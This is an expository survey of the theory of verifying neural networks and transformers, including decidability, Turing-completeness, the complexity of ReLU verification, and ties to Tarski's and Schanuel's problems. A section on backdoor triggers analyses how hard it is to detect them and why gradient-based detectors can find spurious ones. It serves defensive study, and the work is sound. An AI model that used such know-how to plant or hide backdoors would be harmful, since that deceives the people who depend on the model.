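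The string can also contain many rows of 2^N blocks. For each block, attention then finds the most recent earlier block with the same label, which is its neighbour in the previous row, so the transformer can check a tiling of width 2^N. The tiling's rows can record the steps of a machine that counts through every value of a 2^N-bit number, so the shortest accepted string has length at least 2^(2^N). For N = 10, this minimum length is a 309-digit number. A tester who tried every string of practical length would see only rejections, even though the transformer accepts a longer string.

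Some restrictions on masking and tie-breaking reduce the complexity to NEXPTIME. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for other classes of transformers that cannot encode such large counters. Unique-hard attention can do everything that fixed-precision softmax attention can, and possibly more, so the EXPSPACE result doesn't automatically apply to softmax models.

For softmax attention with unlimited precision, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite an undecidability theorem from Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*. It concerns encoders with two attention layers and no positional information, so their answers depend only on how often each letter occurs. Such an encoder can still multiply. Take the string aaabb followed by an end marker, which makes six tokens:

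1. An attention layer with equal weights averages over all positions and gives each one the share of a's, which is 3/6.
2. At each position, a neuron computes ReLU(u − (1 − v)), where u is this share and v is 1 for a b and 0 for anything else. The result is 3/6 at the two b's and 0 elsewhere.
3. Another averaging layer gives (2 × 3/6)/6 = 6/36, which is the product of the two counts divided by the square of the length.

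An encoder can add up such products to test any polynomial equation in the letter counts. An encoder that tests x² = 2y² + 1, where x is the number of a's and y is the number of b's, would accept aaabb because 3² = 2·2² + 1. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide whether an arbitrary encoder of this kind accepts at least one string. Two attention layers are enough because any polynomial equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic ones.

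Transformers can learn to at least approximate this kind of counting. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small softmax transformers to decide whether the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was about 99% on strings of up to 500 letters, the lengths used in training, and 94–97% on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. But the proof requires exact answers at every length, and representing the fractions involved takes more bits as the string grows. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that, with a length limit and finite arithmetic, it is coNP-complete to decide whether a transformer with two attention layers avoids a given output on all inputs.

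### Generating tokens one at a time

When a language model generates text, later passes can use what earlier passes wrote, so the text serves as memory. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule for choosing each token, always takes the token with the highest score. A model's chain of thought is the intermediate tokens it writes before its answer.

A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every function that a Turing machine can compute, some system in the class computes it on inputs of every length. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves this for softmax transformers with chain of thought. Earlier proofs relied on "hardmax" attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions and makes it easier to look up one particular token. Jiang and colleagues instead use attention to count. They simulate a counter machine, which stores whole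 numbers, adds to or subtracts from them, and tests whether they are zero. Counter machines can compute the same functions as Turing machines, but much more slowly. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026), simulating t steps of a Turing machine this way takes a number of tokens exponential in t, and the number of bits per activation grows in proportion to t.

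In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) keep the number of parameters and their precision fixed and lengthen the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can use at once. Their transformer has one layer and one attention head, and uses the window as a queue. Each token stores a tape symbol and the state of the simulated machine. At each step, attention fetches the symbol from the oldest token and combines it with the state in the newest. The feedforward network then looks up the machine's rule for that pair, and the model writes a new token while the oldest one drops out of the window. The number of tokens needed to simulate t steps on s tape cells is proportional to t × s.

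A Turing machine can in turn simulate the transformer by storing the window's contents on its tape. Li and Wang conclude that a fixed-size transformer with a window of s tokens can solve the same problems as a Turing machine with about s cells of memory, provided the window is at least as long as the input. The window therefore has to grow with the memory a computation needs, but not with its running time.

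### Whether a finite-precision transformer is Turing-complete

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with finite precision is not Turing-complete, even with chain of thought. The proof uses tasks in which repeating part of the input keeps changing the answer, such as the sums 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1. With a fixed number of digits, positional encodings eventually repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so no single transformer can give the right answer for every length.

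This seems to contradict Li and Wang, but they have to change the positional encoding whenever they lengthen the window, because it marks which token is the oldest. All their other parameters stay the same. Qiao and colleagues fix the positional encoding too. The theorems differ in what they hold fixed:

| Result | What stays fixed | What grows with the task | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Layers and width | Window and precision | Turing-complete |
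| Li and Wang | Precision and number of parameters | Window, with a positional encoding to match | Turing-complete |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Precision, almost | Window, layers and width | Simulates any Turing machine up to a chosen limit on time or memory |
| Qiao and colleagues | Precision and all parameters, including the positional encoding | Text only | Not Turing-complete |

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most proofs of Turing-completeness concern a family of ever larger models. They compare this to Boolean circuits, where any decidable problem has a circuit for each input length but no single circuit handles all lengths. On this view, such proofs show how much context window or precision a computation needs, not that a deployed model is a universal computer. That seems right, since a deployed model stays the same size throughout a conversation.

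Qiao and colleagues also show that, with unlimited precision, changing one token in a text of n tokens alters the final output of an L-layer transformer by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. This bound tends to zero as the text grows, so the model cannot maintain a fixed margin of confidence on tasks where a single digit can change the answer. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by multiplying attention scores by log n, which makes attention sharper in longer texts. It is an open question whether a fixed transformer with unlimited precision can be Turing-complete without such scaling.

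In practice, model size and context window size seem to matter more than numerical precision. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that rounding activations and attention weights to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is accurate enough for their construction with windows of up to about 10^38 tokens. They also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by a standard search method. The models failed beyond a certain text length. Larger models did better on long texts, but going from 16 to 32 bits had a negligible effect.

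### Counting the contexts

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a model with a fixed window and fixed precision is a finite-state system. Each possible text in the window is one state, and writing a token moves the model to another. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest. They calculated every transition probability for a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, which has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. A table of these probabilities for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would have about 10^9632 non-zero entries.

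A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of one million tokens has (10^5)^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000 possible full-length contexts. Shorter contexts add only about 0.001% to this number.

Under greedy decoding, each context determines the next, so every run must eventually stop or start to repeat, like the machine confined to 32 tape cells. To decide whether the model will ever write a certain phrase, one can run it until the phrase appears, the run stops or a context recurs. The problem is decidable because one can do this for every prompt that fits in the window.

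Detecting a loop takes little memory, because one can run two copies of the model, one twice as fast as the other, and check whether they ever reach the same context at the same moment. The obstacle is time, since a computer that processed 10^30 contexts per second would need more than 10^4,999,962 years to go through every possible context.

Li and Wang's theorem makes it unlikely that any fast method can predict the outcome for all transformers. A transformer can carry out any computation that fits in its window, so such a method would also solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Most runs might still repeat or stop far sooner than the worst case, and a better method might avoid running the model.

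Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so if tokens are sampled at random, Zekri and colleagues' Markov chain can get from any context to any context that fills the window. A model that kept sampling forever would eventually write every phrase that fits in its window, however well it was trained. "Never writes this phrase" is therefore false for every such model unless the software excludes improbable tokens, as it often does. A useful specification would instead limit the probability that the phrase appears within a given number of tokens.

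### Memory outside the window

These counts are for systems that lose text when it leaves the window. Many other systems keep some of that text, and Cui and colleagues show that a system's computing power depends heavily on how it keeps the text.

Some systems replace old text with a summary whenever the context window fills up, as coding agents such as Claude Code can do. Their memory then has a fixed size however long the input is, so they are finite-state machines. They can recognise only regular languages and cannot, for example, check whether inputs of every length are palindromes. Questions about what they accept are decidable, even for inputs of unlimited length.

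Other systems keep the whole text outside the context window. In the version that Cui and colleagues analyse, the model deletes the first token of the text at each step and appends a new one at the end. The text never becomes longer than the original input, so each run is still finite-state. Even with a window of two tokens, such a system can simulate any Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input. Whether some input of any length leads to a given output is therefore undecidable, because a longer input gives the simulated machine more memory.

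If the model may sometimes append two tokens in a step, the text can grow without limit and the system becomes Turing-complete. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) demonstrated this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) did the same with fewer rules and Meta's open-weight Llama 4 in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. Both papers use a Lag system, which looks up the first two symbols of a string in a table of rules, appends one or two symbols at the end and deletes the first. A table with 1,857 rules is enough to simulate a universal Turing machine.

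Lewandowski and colleagues used an automated search to find a prompt that made Llama 4 apply all 1,857 rules correctly under greedy decoding. The model receives only the prompt and two symbols at each step, so these 1,857 checks cover every possible case. Even though the weights and the prompt are fixed, no algorithm can decide for every starting string whether the process will stop.

The result has little to do with Llama 4 in particular. Lewandowski and colleagues got the same behaviour from untrained networks with random weights, after training a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols. The model contributes only a lookup table, which one can verify completely. The undecidability comes from the unlimited string and the loop that manages it.

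### Agents with tools

An agent is a language model in a loop with software that stores information and carries out actions for it. Qiao and colleagues prove that agents can be Turing-complete even if their transformers have finite precision. In their construction, one transformer decides whether to stop, another works out the next step of the simulated machine, and a simple tool writes the result to memory. The precision depends on the machine but not on the length of the input.

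They also compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. The agent picked one operation at a time, calculated it without a calculator and wrote the result back into the expression. On expressions with 30 operations, this raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, the agent was sometimes no better than the single model, or was worse, because a mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong. The experiment is evidence that external memory makes long calculations more reliable, but no experiment on expressions of limited length can test Turing-completeness.

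An agent that can run code doesn't need such a construction. Cui and colleagues note that if the surrounding software can execute Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the model is. Predicting everything such an agent might do includes predicting every program it might write.

*SoK* (2025), a paper on the security of language-model agents, infers that predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, and concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. The first claim is right for a general method that covers all agents with unlimited memory and time. The second doesn't follow, because undecidability doesn't rule out estimating how often a particular agent takes the action or proving that a particular agent never does.

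Real agents also have finite storage. One terabyte has about 10^(2.4 trillion) possible states, so questions about an isolated agent with that much storage are decidable in principle, but even less practical to answer than questions about the model alone. Limiting the number of steps helps more because it rules out endless runs, but the verifier still has to consider everything that websites and other outside sources might return.

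Verifying the software that carries out the agent's actions may be much easier than predicting the model's choices. If an agent can act only through a fixed set of tools and none of them can transfer money, it cannot transfer money, whatever text the model writes. Proving this requires analyzing the tools but not the weights. If one of the tools runs arbitrary code, the proof must also cover the sandbox, the restricted environment where that code runs.

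## Proofs that fixed-size networks can be decided, and at what cost

An algorithm can decide whether a feedforward ReLU network meets a given specification written with linear inequalities (Bollig's theorem). However, the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### Trying every activation pattern

A ReLU neuron is active if its weighted sum is positive and inactive otherwise. An activation pattern is a list of which neurons are active. Among the inputs that produce a given pattern, every neuron's output is a linear function of the input, so an algorithm can search for violations one pattern at a time:

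1. Choose a pattern and write down the linear inequalities that an input must satisfy to produce it.
2. Add the inequalities that define the allowed inputs, and one that says the output violates the specification.
3. Use linear programming, a fast standard method for systems of linear inequalities, to look for an input that satisfies all of them.
4. If there is such an input, report it as a counterexample. If not, go on to the next pattern.

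If no pattern gives a counterexample, the network meets the specification.

Bollig's approximate maximum network, which was nearly right on three test inputs, is small enough to check this way by hand. Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 10, and that the output must be within 0.1 of the larger input. Three neurons have 2³ = 8 patterns. On these inputs, the first neuron is inactive only at (0, 0), where the output is 0.07 and the specification holds. All other inputs produce one of three patterns:

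| Inputs | Active neurons | Output minus the larger input |
|---|---|---|
| x2 at least x1 | 1 and 2 | 0.07 − 0.0048x1 − 0.0028x2 |
| x2 between about 0.09x1 and x1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.07 − 0.0057x1 − 0.0019x2 |
| x2 below about 0.09x1 | 1 and 3 | 0.07 + 0.0783x1 − 0.9511x2 |

For the first two patterns, the error stays between −0.006 and 0.07. For the last, it reaches 0.853 at the input (10, 0), where the network outputs 10.853, so the network violates the specification. If the specification had allowed errors of up to 0.9, the same calculation would have proved that the network meets it.

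A network with N neurons has 2^N patterns. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10^90, and a computer that solved a billion linear programs per second would need more than 10^73 years to try them all. For a million neurons, the number of patterns has 301,030 digits.

Often most of these patterns cannot occur. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) uses this fact to verify networks with one hidden layer. If such a network has two inputs, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the plane of inputs. With 300 neurons, these lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, and the algorithm solves one linear program for each. The running time is polynomial in the number of neurons if everything else is fixed.

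The number of inputs matters much more. With 300 inputs, 300 neurons can produce all 2^300 patterns, and even a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image requires 784 inputs. Practical tools use branch and bound to rule out many patterns at once, but their worst-case running time is still exponential.

### A network built from a logical formula

The reachability problem is to decide whether some allowed input leads to an output in a given region. For feedforward ReLU networks, this problem is NP-complete, so every "yes" answer has a short proof.

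*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) describes a short proof of a violation, consisting of the activation pattern and the part of the specification that the output violates. The proof need not include the input, because a single linear program can confirm that a suitable input exists.

To prove that reachability is among the hardest problems of this kind, one can translate logical formulas into networks. The problem 3-SAT asks whether a formula such as

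(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c)

can be true for some choice of true and false values. Each bracket is a clause made of three literals, which are variables or their negations. 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem, so if a fast method could answer every reachability question, it could also solve every problem in NP.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a compact version of the translation. The network for this formula has three inputs, one for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has 17 further neurons:

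- **Literals (12 neurons).** For an input z, the value of the variable is 2·ReLU(z − 1/2) − 2·ReLU(z − 1), and the value of its negation is 2·ReLU(1/2 − z) − 2·ReLU(−z). If z is 1, these are 1 and 0. If z is 0, they are 0 and 1.
- **Clauses (4 neurons).** The network adds up the values of a clause's three literals to get s, then computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). The result is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is.
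- **Output (1 neuron).** The last neuron adds the values of the two clauses.

The input (1, 0, 0) sets a to true and b and c to false. The first clause holds because of a and the second holds because of "not c", so the output is 2. The input (1, 0, 1) makes every literal in the second clause false, so the output is 1. For inputs of 0 and 1, the output is 2 exactly when both clauses hold.

A verifier also has to consider inputs between 0 and 1. Wurm proves that these never give a higher output than the nearest true/false assignment, because a variable and its negation can never both have positive values. For example, the network outputs 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 on (0.9, 0.4, 0.3) and 2 on the nearest assignment, (1, 0, 0). At exactly 1/2, a variable and its negation both have the value 0, so the network outputs 0 on (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

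The same construction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 4n + 2m + 1 neurons, not counting the inputs. The network's output can reach m if some assignment of the variables makes the formula true, and otherwise never exceeds m − 1. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 1,201 neurons, so the network for a difficult logical puzzle can be tiny by modern standards.

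Verification is the opposite problem of deciding whether every allowed input gives an acceptable output. It is coNP-complete, and its "no" answers are the ones that have short proofs. Proving that the output of Wurm's network never exceeds m − 1/2 amounts to proving that the formula has no solution, and no known method always gives a short proof of that. If every safe network had a short proof of safety, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

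Wurm's network has two hidden layers, but *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. This is consistent with Ferlez and Shoukry's polynomial-time algorithm because their algorithm assumes a fixed number of inputs, while the hardness proof allows the number to grow.

### How quantifiers determine the cost

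Verification involves many properties besides robustness, and for a decade researchers classified them one by one. Wurm's 2026 paper gives a general method. A neuron with the weighted sum z and the output y satisfies

(z > 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).

Joining these conditions for all neurons with "and" gives a formula that describes the whole network, with length proportional to the network's size. The formula is in the language of real addition, which allows adding and comparing real numbers and multiplying them by known constants, but not multiplying two unknowns.

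A property of the network is then a sentence in this language that begins with quantifiers, such as "for all allowed inputs". In 1985 Eduardo Sontag proved that the difficulty of deciding such sentences depends on how often "there is" and "for all" alternate. Sentences with only "there is" are in NP, and those with only "for all" are in coNP. Sentences with "there is ... for all" or "for all ... there is" are in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that starts with NP and coNP. A "there is ... for all" problem would be in NP if a computer could get instant answers to coNP questions.

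Sontag's theorem gives an upper limit on the difficulty of every such property. Showing that a property is that hard requires a separate proof, usually a translation from logical formulas like the one above. The table lists results for ReLU networks. For robustness, the size of an input change is the largest change to any single number in the input.

| Property | Question | Quantifiers | Complexity |
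|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Does some allowed input give an output in a certain region? | There is | NP-complete |
| Robustness | Do all inputs close to a given one get the same label? | For all | coNP-complete |
| Equivalence | Do two networks compute the same function? | For all | coNP-complete |
| Monotonicity | Does the output never fall when a certain input rises? | For all | coNP-complete |
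| Non-interference | Does the output never depend on the secret inputs? | For all | coNP-complete |
| Inversion resistance | Are all inputs that give outputs in a certain region close together? | For all | coNP-complete |
| Minimality | Does every smaller network compute a different function? | For all ... there is | In the second level, hardness open |
| Backdoor trigger from a finite alphabet | Does some pattern of pixels force a certain label on every image? | There is ... for all | Complete for the second level |
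| Backdoor trigger with any real values | The same question | There is ... for all | In the second level, hardness open |
| Weight faults | Can small changes to the weights, with some allowed input, give an unsafe output? | There is | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |
| Safety with uncertain weights | Is the output safe for all such changes and all allowed inputs? | For all | Complete for the universal theory of the reals |

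In practice, properties with the same complexity can often share a solver. To check non-interference, for example, one makes two copies of the network, gives them the same public inputs but separate secret ones, and asks whether their outputs always agree. A tool that checks whether two networks are equivalent can do this without modification. Robustness verifiers can also check monotonicity, which regulators sometimes require of credit scores and insurance prices.

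For inversion resistance, a "yes" is bad for privacy because an output in the region then reveals approximately what the input was. The hardness proof relies on cases in which no input produces an output in the region, so it is open whether the problem is still hard when at least one input is known to produce one.

Wurm points out that exact non-interference is too strict for most trained networks. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the output will usually depend on it at least slightly. Wurm proposes comparing two groups instead, requiring that for every input from one group, some input from the other gives nearly the same output. This adds a "there is" after the "for all", which moves the problem into the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Another relaxation, which is easier to decide, requires that any two inputs with the same public part give outputs that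 differ by at most a fixed amount. This condition uses only "for all", so Wurm's general result places it in coNP.

### Backdoor triggers

A network with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an attacker's chosen label to any input that carries a certain trigger, such as a small patch of pixels in one corner. Wurm asks whether some choice of pixel values for a given patch makes the network give the chosen label to every image carrying it. Each pixel has finitely many possible values, as in a digital image.

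The network from the previous example can illustrate this. Add a second output that is always 1.5, and let the larger output determine the label. The network then chooses label 2 whenever the original output is below 1.5, which for inputs of 0 and 1 means that at least one clause fails. Let the attacker control the inputs for b and c, while a can be anything. A trigger would have to make the formula false whatever a is. None of the four possible settings does so:

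- If b is 1, both clauses hold.
- If b and c are both 0, setting a to 1 makes both clauses hold.
- If b is 0 and c is 1, setting a to 0 makes both clauses hold.

In general, deciding whether a trigger exists means deciding whether some setting of the attacker's variables makes the remaining formula unsatisfiable. This problem is a standard complete problem for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so detecting backdoor triggers from a finite alphabet is also complete for that level.

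Wurm's proof that backdoor detection is harder than robustness certification assumes that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, meaning that its levels are distinct. Most complexity theorists believe this but nobody has proved it, so Wurm's phrase "provably harder than robustness certification" slightly overstates the result. If the assumption holds, no method can find every trigger using only polynomially many queries to a robustness verifier.

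A method can still try every trigger if the patch is small. A patch of one greyscale pixel has 256 possible values, so the method needs 256 questions. A 3-by-3-pixel patch has 256^9, or about 5 × 10^21, possible triggers. Detection tools such as Neural Cleanse therefore search for triggers heuristically and may miss one.

Many of these tools also let pixel values vary continuously so that gradients can guide the search. This changes the answer in the example. If the attacker sets b to 0 and c to 1/2, then c and "not c" are both 0. The first clause depends only on a and the second only on "not a". These can't both be positive, so the output is at most 1 and the network chooses label 2 for every value of a. The continuous search has found a "trigger" that no allowed pixel values can produce. Wurm suggests that this may be why gradient-based tools sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted,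 but doesn't test the explanation on trained networks.

These results concern the worst case over all networks. (Cryptographers have separately shown how to plant specific backdoors that no efficient method can detect.)

### Why uncertain weights are harder than uncertain inputs

In the verification problems discussed so far, the weights are known exactly. In hardware, however, radiation or an attacker can flip bits in memory, and analog chips store every weight with a small error. Engineers may therefore want to prove that a network is safe for all weights within some tolerance.

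Such a proof involves a different kind of arithmetic. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight. If the weight is 0.3 and the value x is unknown, the product 0.3x is linear, but if the weight w is also unknown, the product wx multiplies two unknowns. Later layers multiply the result by more unknown weights, so the network's output becomes a polynomial in the unknowns. With fixed weights, unknowns are never multiplied together, however many layers the network has.

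Wurm's construction shows what such products can express, even in a network whose neurons output their weighted sums without an activation function. The input is always 1. Two uncertain weights, a and b, give two neurons the values a and b. A third uncertain weight, q, is used in two places and gives two more neurons the values q and q·a. The conditions q = b, q·a = 1 and a = b + b define the unsafe region. Together they require 2b² = 1, so the network can reach the region only if b is 1/√2 and a is √2.

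These numbers are irrational, so nobody can prove the fault by writing out the faulty weights as fractions. The usual argument for membership in NP therefore fails, because it relies on linear conditions, which have a solution in fractions whenever they have any solution.

Wurm combines many such conditions to prove that finding a fault is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Alfred Tarski showed that this problem is decidable, although the same problem for whole numbers is not. The real-number version is at least as hard as every problem in NP and can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Whether it is strictly harder than NP is an open question.

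Reachability is much easier to decide when the weights are fixed. If the weights are known and the neurons apply no activation function, the network computes a single linear function, and Wurm's 2024 paper shows that polynomial-time algorithms can decide reachability, robustness and equivalence. Making the weights uncertain is enough to raise reachability to the complexity of the theory of the reals. More precise hardware doesn't remove the difficulty, because the proof still works if the tolerances shrink in proportion to any fixed power of the network's size.

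Many complete verifiers translate a network into linear constraints with a yes/no variable for each neuron that might be active or inactive. This method fails if the weights are also unknown, because the constraints are no longer linear. Wurm's theorem implies that no efficient reformulation can restore the linear form for all networks unless the existential theory of the reals is no harder than NP.

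The proof requires the network to use some weights in two places, as convolutional networks do when they apply the same filter across an image. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is as hard if each weight appears only once, or if only a single weight is uncertain. The irrational solutions also require weights that can vary continuously, as on an analog chip. In digital memory, a faulty weight has finitely many possible values. Finding a fault is then in NP again, because a proof of a fault can list the faulty weights and an activation pattern.

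### What hardness means after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P, the class of problems that such algorithms can solve, is not equal to NP. Whether P equals NP is still open, as Lance Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* on the blog Computational Complexity (4 November 2026). Even if they differ, the best algorithm for an NP-complete problem might be much faster than trying every possibility.

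To make more precise predictions, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It says that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables, for some constant c above 0. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false, along with a version in Lean. Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm's running time is

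2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))),

apart from a polynomial factor. The O hides a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. It does so very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 when n is 65,536 and still about 0.66 when n is 2^100.

At least two lower bounds for network verification lost their support as a result. One, for networks with few inputs, comes from *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), which considers whether a ReLU network with d inputs and ℓ layers ever has a positive output. If the network's description is N bits long, enumeration takes about N^((ℓ−1)d) steps. For three layers and ten inputs this is N^20, so doubling the length of the description multiplies the time by about a million. The paper proved that, if ETH holds, no algorithm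 can have an exponent that grows more slowly than (ℓ + d)², which would have made enumeration close to the best possible method.

The other bound follows from Wurm's translation of formulas. The network has only 4n + 2m + 1 neurons, and under ETH, 3-SAT is exponentially hard even for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n. An algorithm that verified every network in time subexponential in the number of neurons would therefore contradict ETH, and such an algorithm may now exist.

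Both bounds might still be true even though the assumption behind them is false. The translations in their proofs also remain valid. For example, an algorithm that beat the bound for networks with few inputs would still give an unexpectedly fast way to find solutions of certain formulas with exactly k true variables. But the false assumption was the reason to think such a fast method impossible.

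The refutation also doesn't provide a faster verifier. Fortnow explains that the new algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a neural network has the same problem, since it requires variables for the digits of the numbers and the steps of the arithmetic. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the algorithm speeds up the search for short proofs in general, but the saving depends on how long a proof takes to check. For a network, checking a proof includes solving a linear program, which takes far more steps than there are neurons, so the saving is too small to make the search faster than trying all 2^N patterns.

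Even for logical formulas, the speed-up is purely theoretical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it searches exhaustively on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger formula. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat existing solvers.

Neither the completeness results in the table nor the undecidability proofs for recurrent networks and transformers depend on ETH. If P and NP differ, no algorithm can verify all ReLU networks in polynomial time, just as before October 2026. The open question is how far above polynomial the running time must be.

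Bill Gasarch proposed a weaker replacement for ETH in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026): for some constant c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. The new algorithm is far too slow to contradict this. If the conjecture is true, Wurm's translation implies a similar lower bound for verification, with a smaller c because a formula with n variables can have about n³ different clauses. The worst-case time would still grow faster than any polynomial in the number of neurons.

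## How the activation function and number format change the answer

The decision procedure for ReLU networks assumes that the activation function is linear on each side of zero and that the network computes with exact fractions. Many networks use curved activation functions, and every deployed network rounds its numbers. Either difference can affect whether verification is decidable and how hard it is.

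### Why curved activations are different

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Another common activation function, tanh, has the same shape but rises from −1 to 1. Neither is linear on any interval, so listing the active neurons no longer reduces the network to linear inequalities.

The outputs of a sigmoid network are usually not fractions, even if all weights and inputs are. For example, two sigmoid neurons in a row compute σ(σ(x)), which for x = 1 is 0.6750375..., with infinitely many digits. If the specification limits the output to 0.675, computing five digits is enough to show a violation. In general, a program can compute digits until the output is clearly above or below the limit, but it runs forever if the output equals the limit. A verifier for sigmoid networks therefore needs some way to recognise this case.

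Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) knew of no verification algorithm that always finishes with a correct answer for networks with smooth activations. Their paper, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connects the question of whether one exists to a much older question in logic.

### Tarski's exponential function problem

Tarski's decision procedure covers statements about real numbers that use addition, multiplication and comparison. In the 1950s, Tarski asked whether such statements are still decidable if they also use the exponential function e^x. This question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, is still open.

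Adding the sine function as well makes the statements undecidable. Since sin(πx) is 0 exactly when x is an integer, a statement that uses sine can express that a polynomial equation has an integer solution. The exponential function never repeats, so it can't be used to define the integers in this way.

A solution to Tarski's problem would also settle verification for sigmoid networks. One can describe a sigmoid neuron with input x and output y by the equation

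(e^x + 1) · y = e^x,

and a similar equation describes tanh. Together with the linear equations for the weights, these turn "some allowed input gives an unsafe output" into a statement of the kind Tarski asked about.

Isac and colleagues also prove a converse, in which a verifier for networks would solve Tarski's problem:

1. Tarski's problem includes statements that alternate "for all" and "there is", while a verifier only determines whether there is an input of a certain kind. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown that it is enough to decide "there is" statements about a tamer function, e^(1/(1+x²)).
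2. These statements can multiply two unknowns, but a network only multiplies unknowns by fixed weights. Logarithms solve this problem, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive numbers. Negative numbers and zero need separate cases.
3. The logarithm itself comes from activation functions. One of them, NLReLU, computes ln(ReLU(x) + 1), so NLReLU(x − 1) is ln x if x is at least 1. For x between 0 and 1, ln x equals σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x). To obtain σ⁻¹(x), the network takes an extra input a, and the specification requires that σ(a) = x.

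For x = 1/2, the three terms in the last formula are 0, −ln 3 and ln 1.5, which add up to ln(1/2), or about −0.693.

The converse has been proved only for networks that can use NLReLU, an activation function that is rare in practice. Isac and colleagues hope to remove this requirement. Until someone does, it remains possible that exact verification of ordinary sigmoid networks is decidable even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. Exact verification is known to be decidable for those with a single hidden layer.

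### Schanuel's conjecture

In 1996 Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Under the conjecture, if the numbers z1, ..., zn are linearly independent over the rational numbers (none is a sum of rational multiples of the others), then at least n of the 2n numbers z1, ..., zn, e^z1, ..., e^zn are algebraically independent. This means that no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects those n numbers. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (Kojelis and Lutz, 2026) states the conjecture in terms of transcendence degree.

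The network σ(σ(x)) at x = 1 is an example of how the conjecture rules out ties. Take z1 = 1 and z2 = σ(1) = e/(1 + e), which are linearly independent over the rationals because e is irrational. According to the conjecture, at least two of the numbers 1, σ(1), e and e^σ(1) are algebraically independent. These two can't include 1, and they can't be σ(1) and e, because σ(1) is computed from e by a rational formula. One of them must therefore be e^σ(1), so e^σ(1) is irrational. If the network's output were a rational number p, e^σ(1) would equal p/(1 − p), which is rational. The output therefore never ties with a rational limit, and computing enough digits always settles the comparison.

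The conjecture was still unproved in October 2026. Kojelis and Lutz call it a famous unsolved problem, and *Counting Bessel zeros and applications* (2026), from the same month, assumes it. This may change soon. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

A proof of Schanuel's conjecture would make exact verification of sigmoid networks decidable, though not necessarily fast. It would also make other problems decidable. *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, by Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, surveys algorithms that need the conjecture to guarantee that they finish or that their answers are correct. A counterexample to the conjecture would not prove that verification is undecidable.

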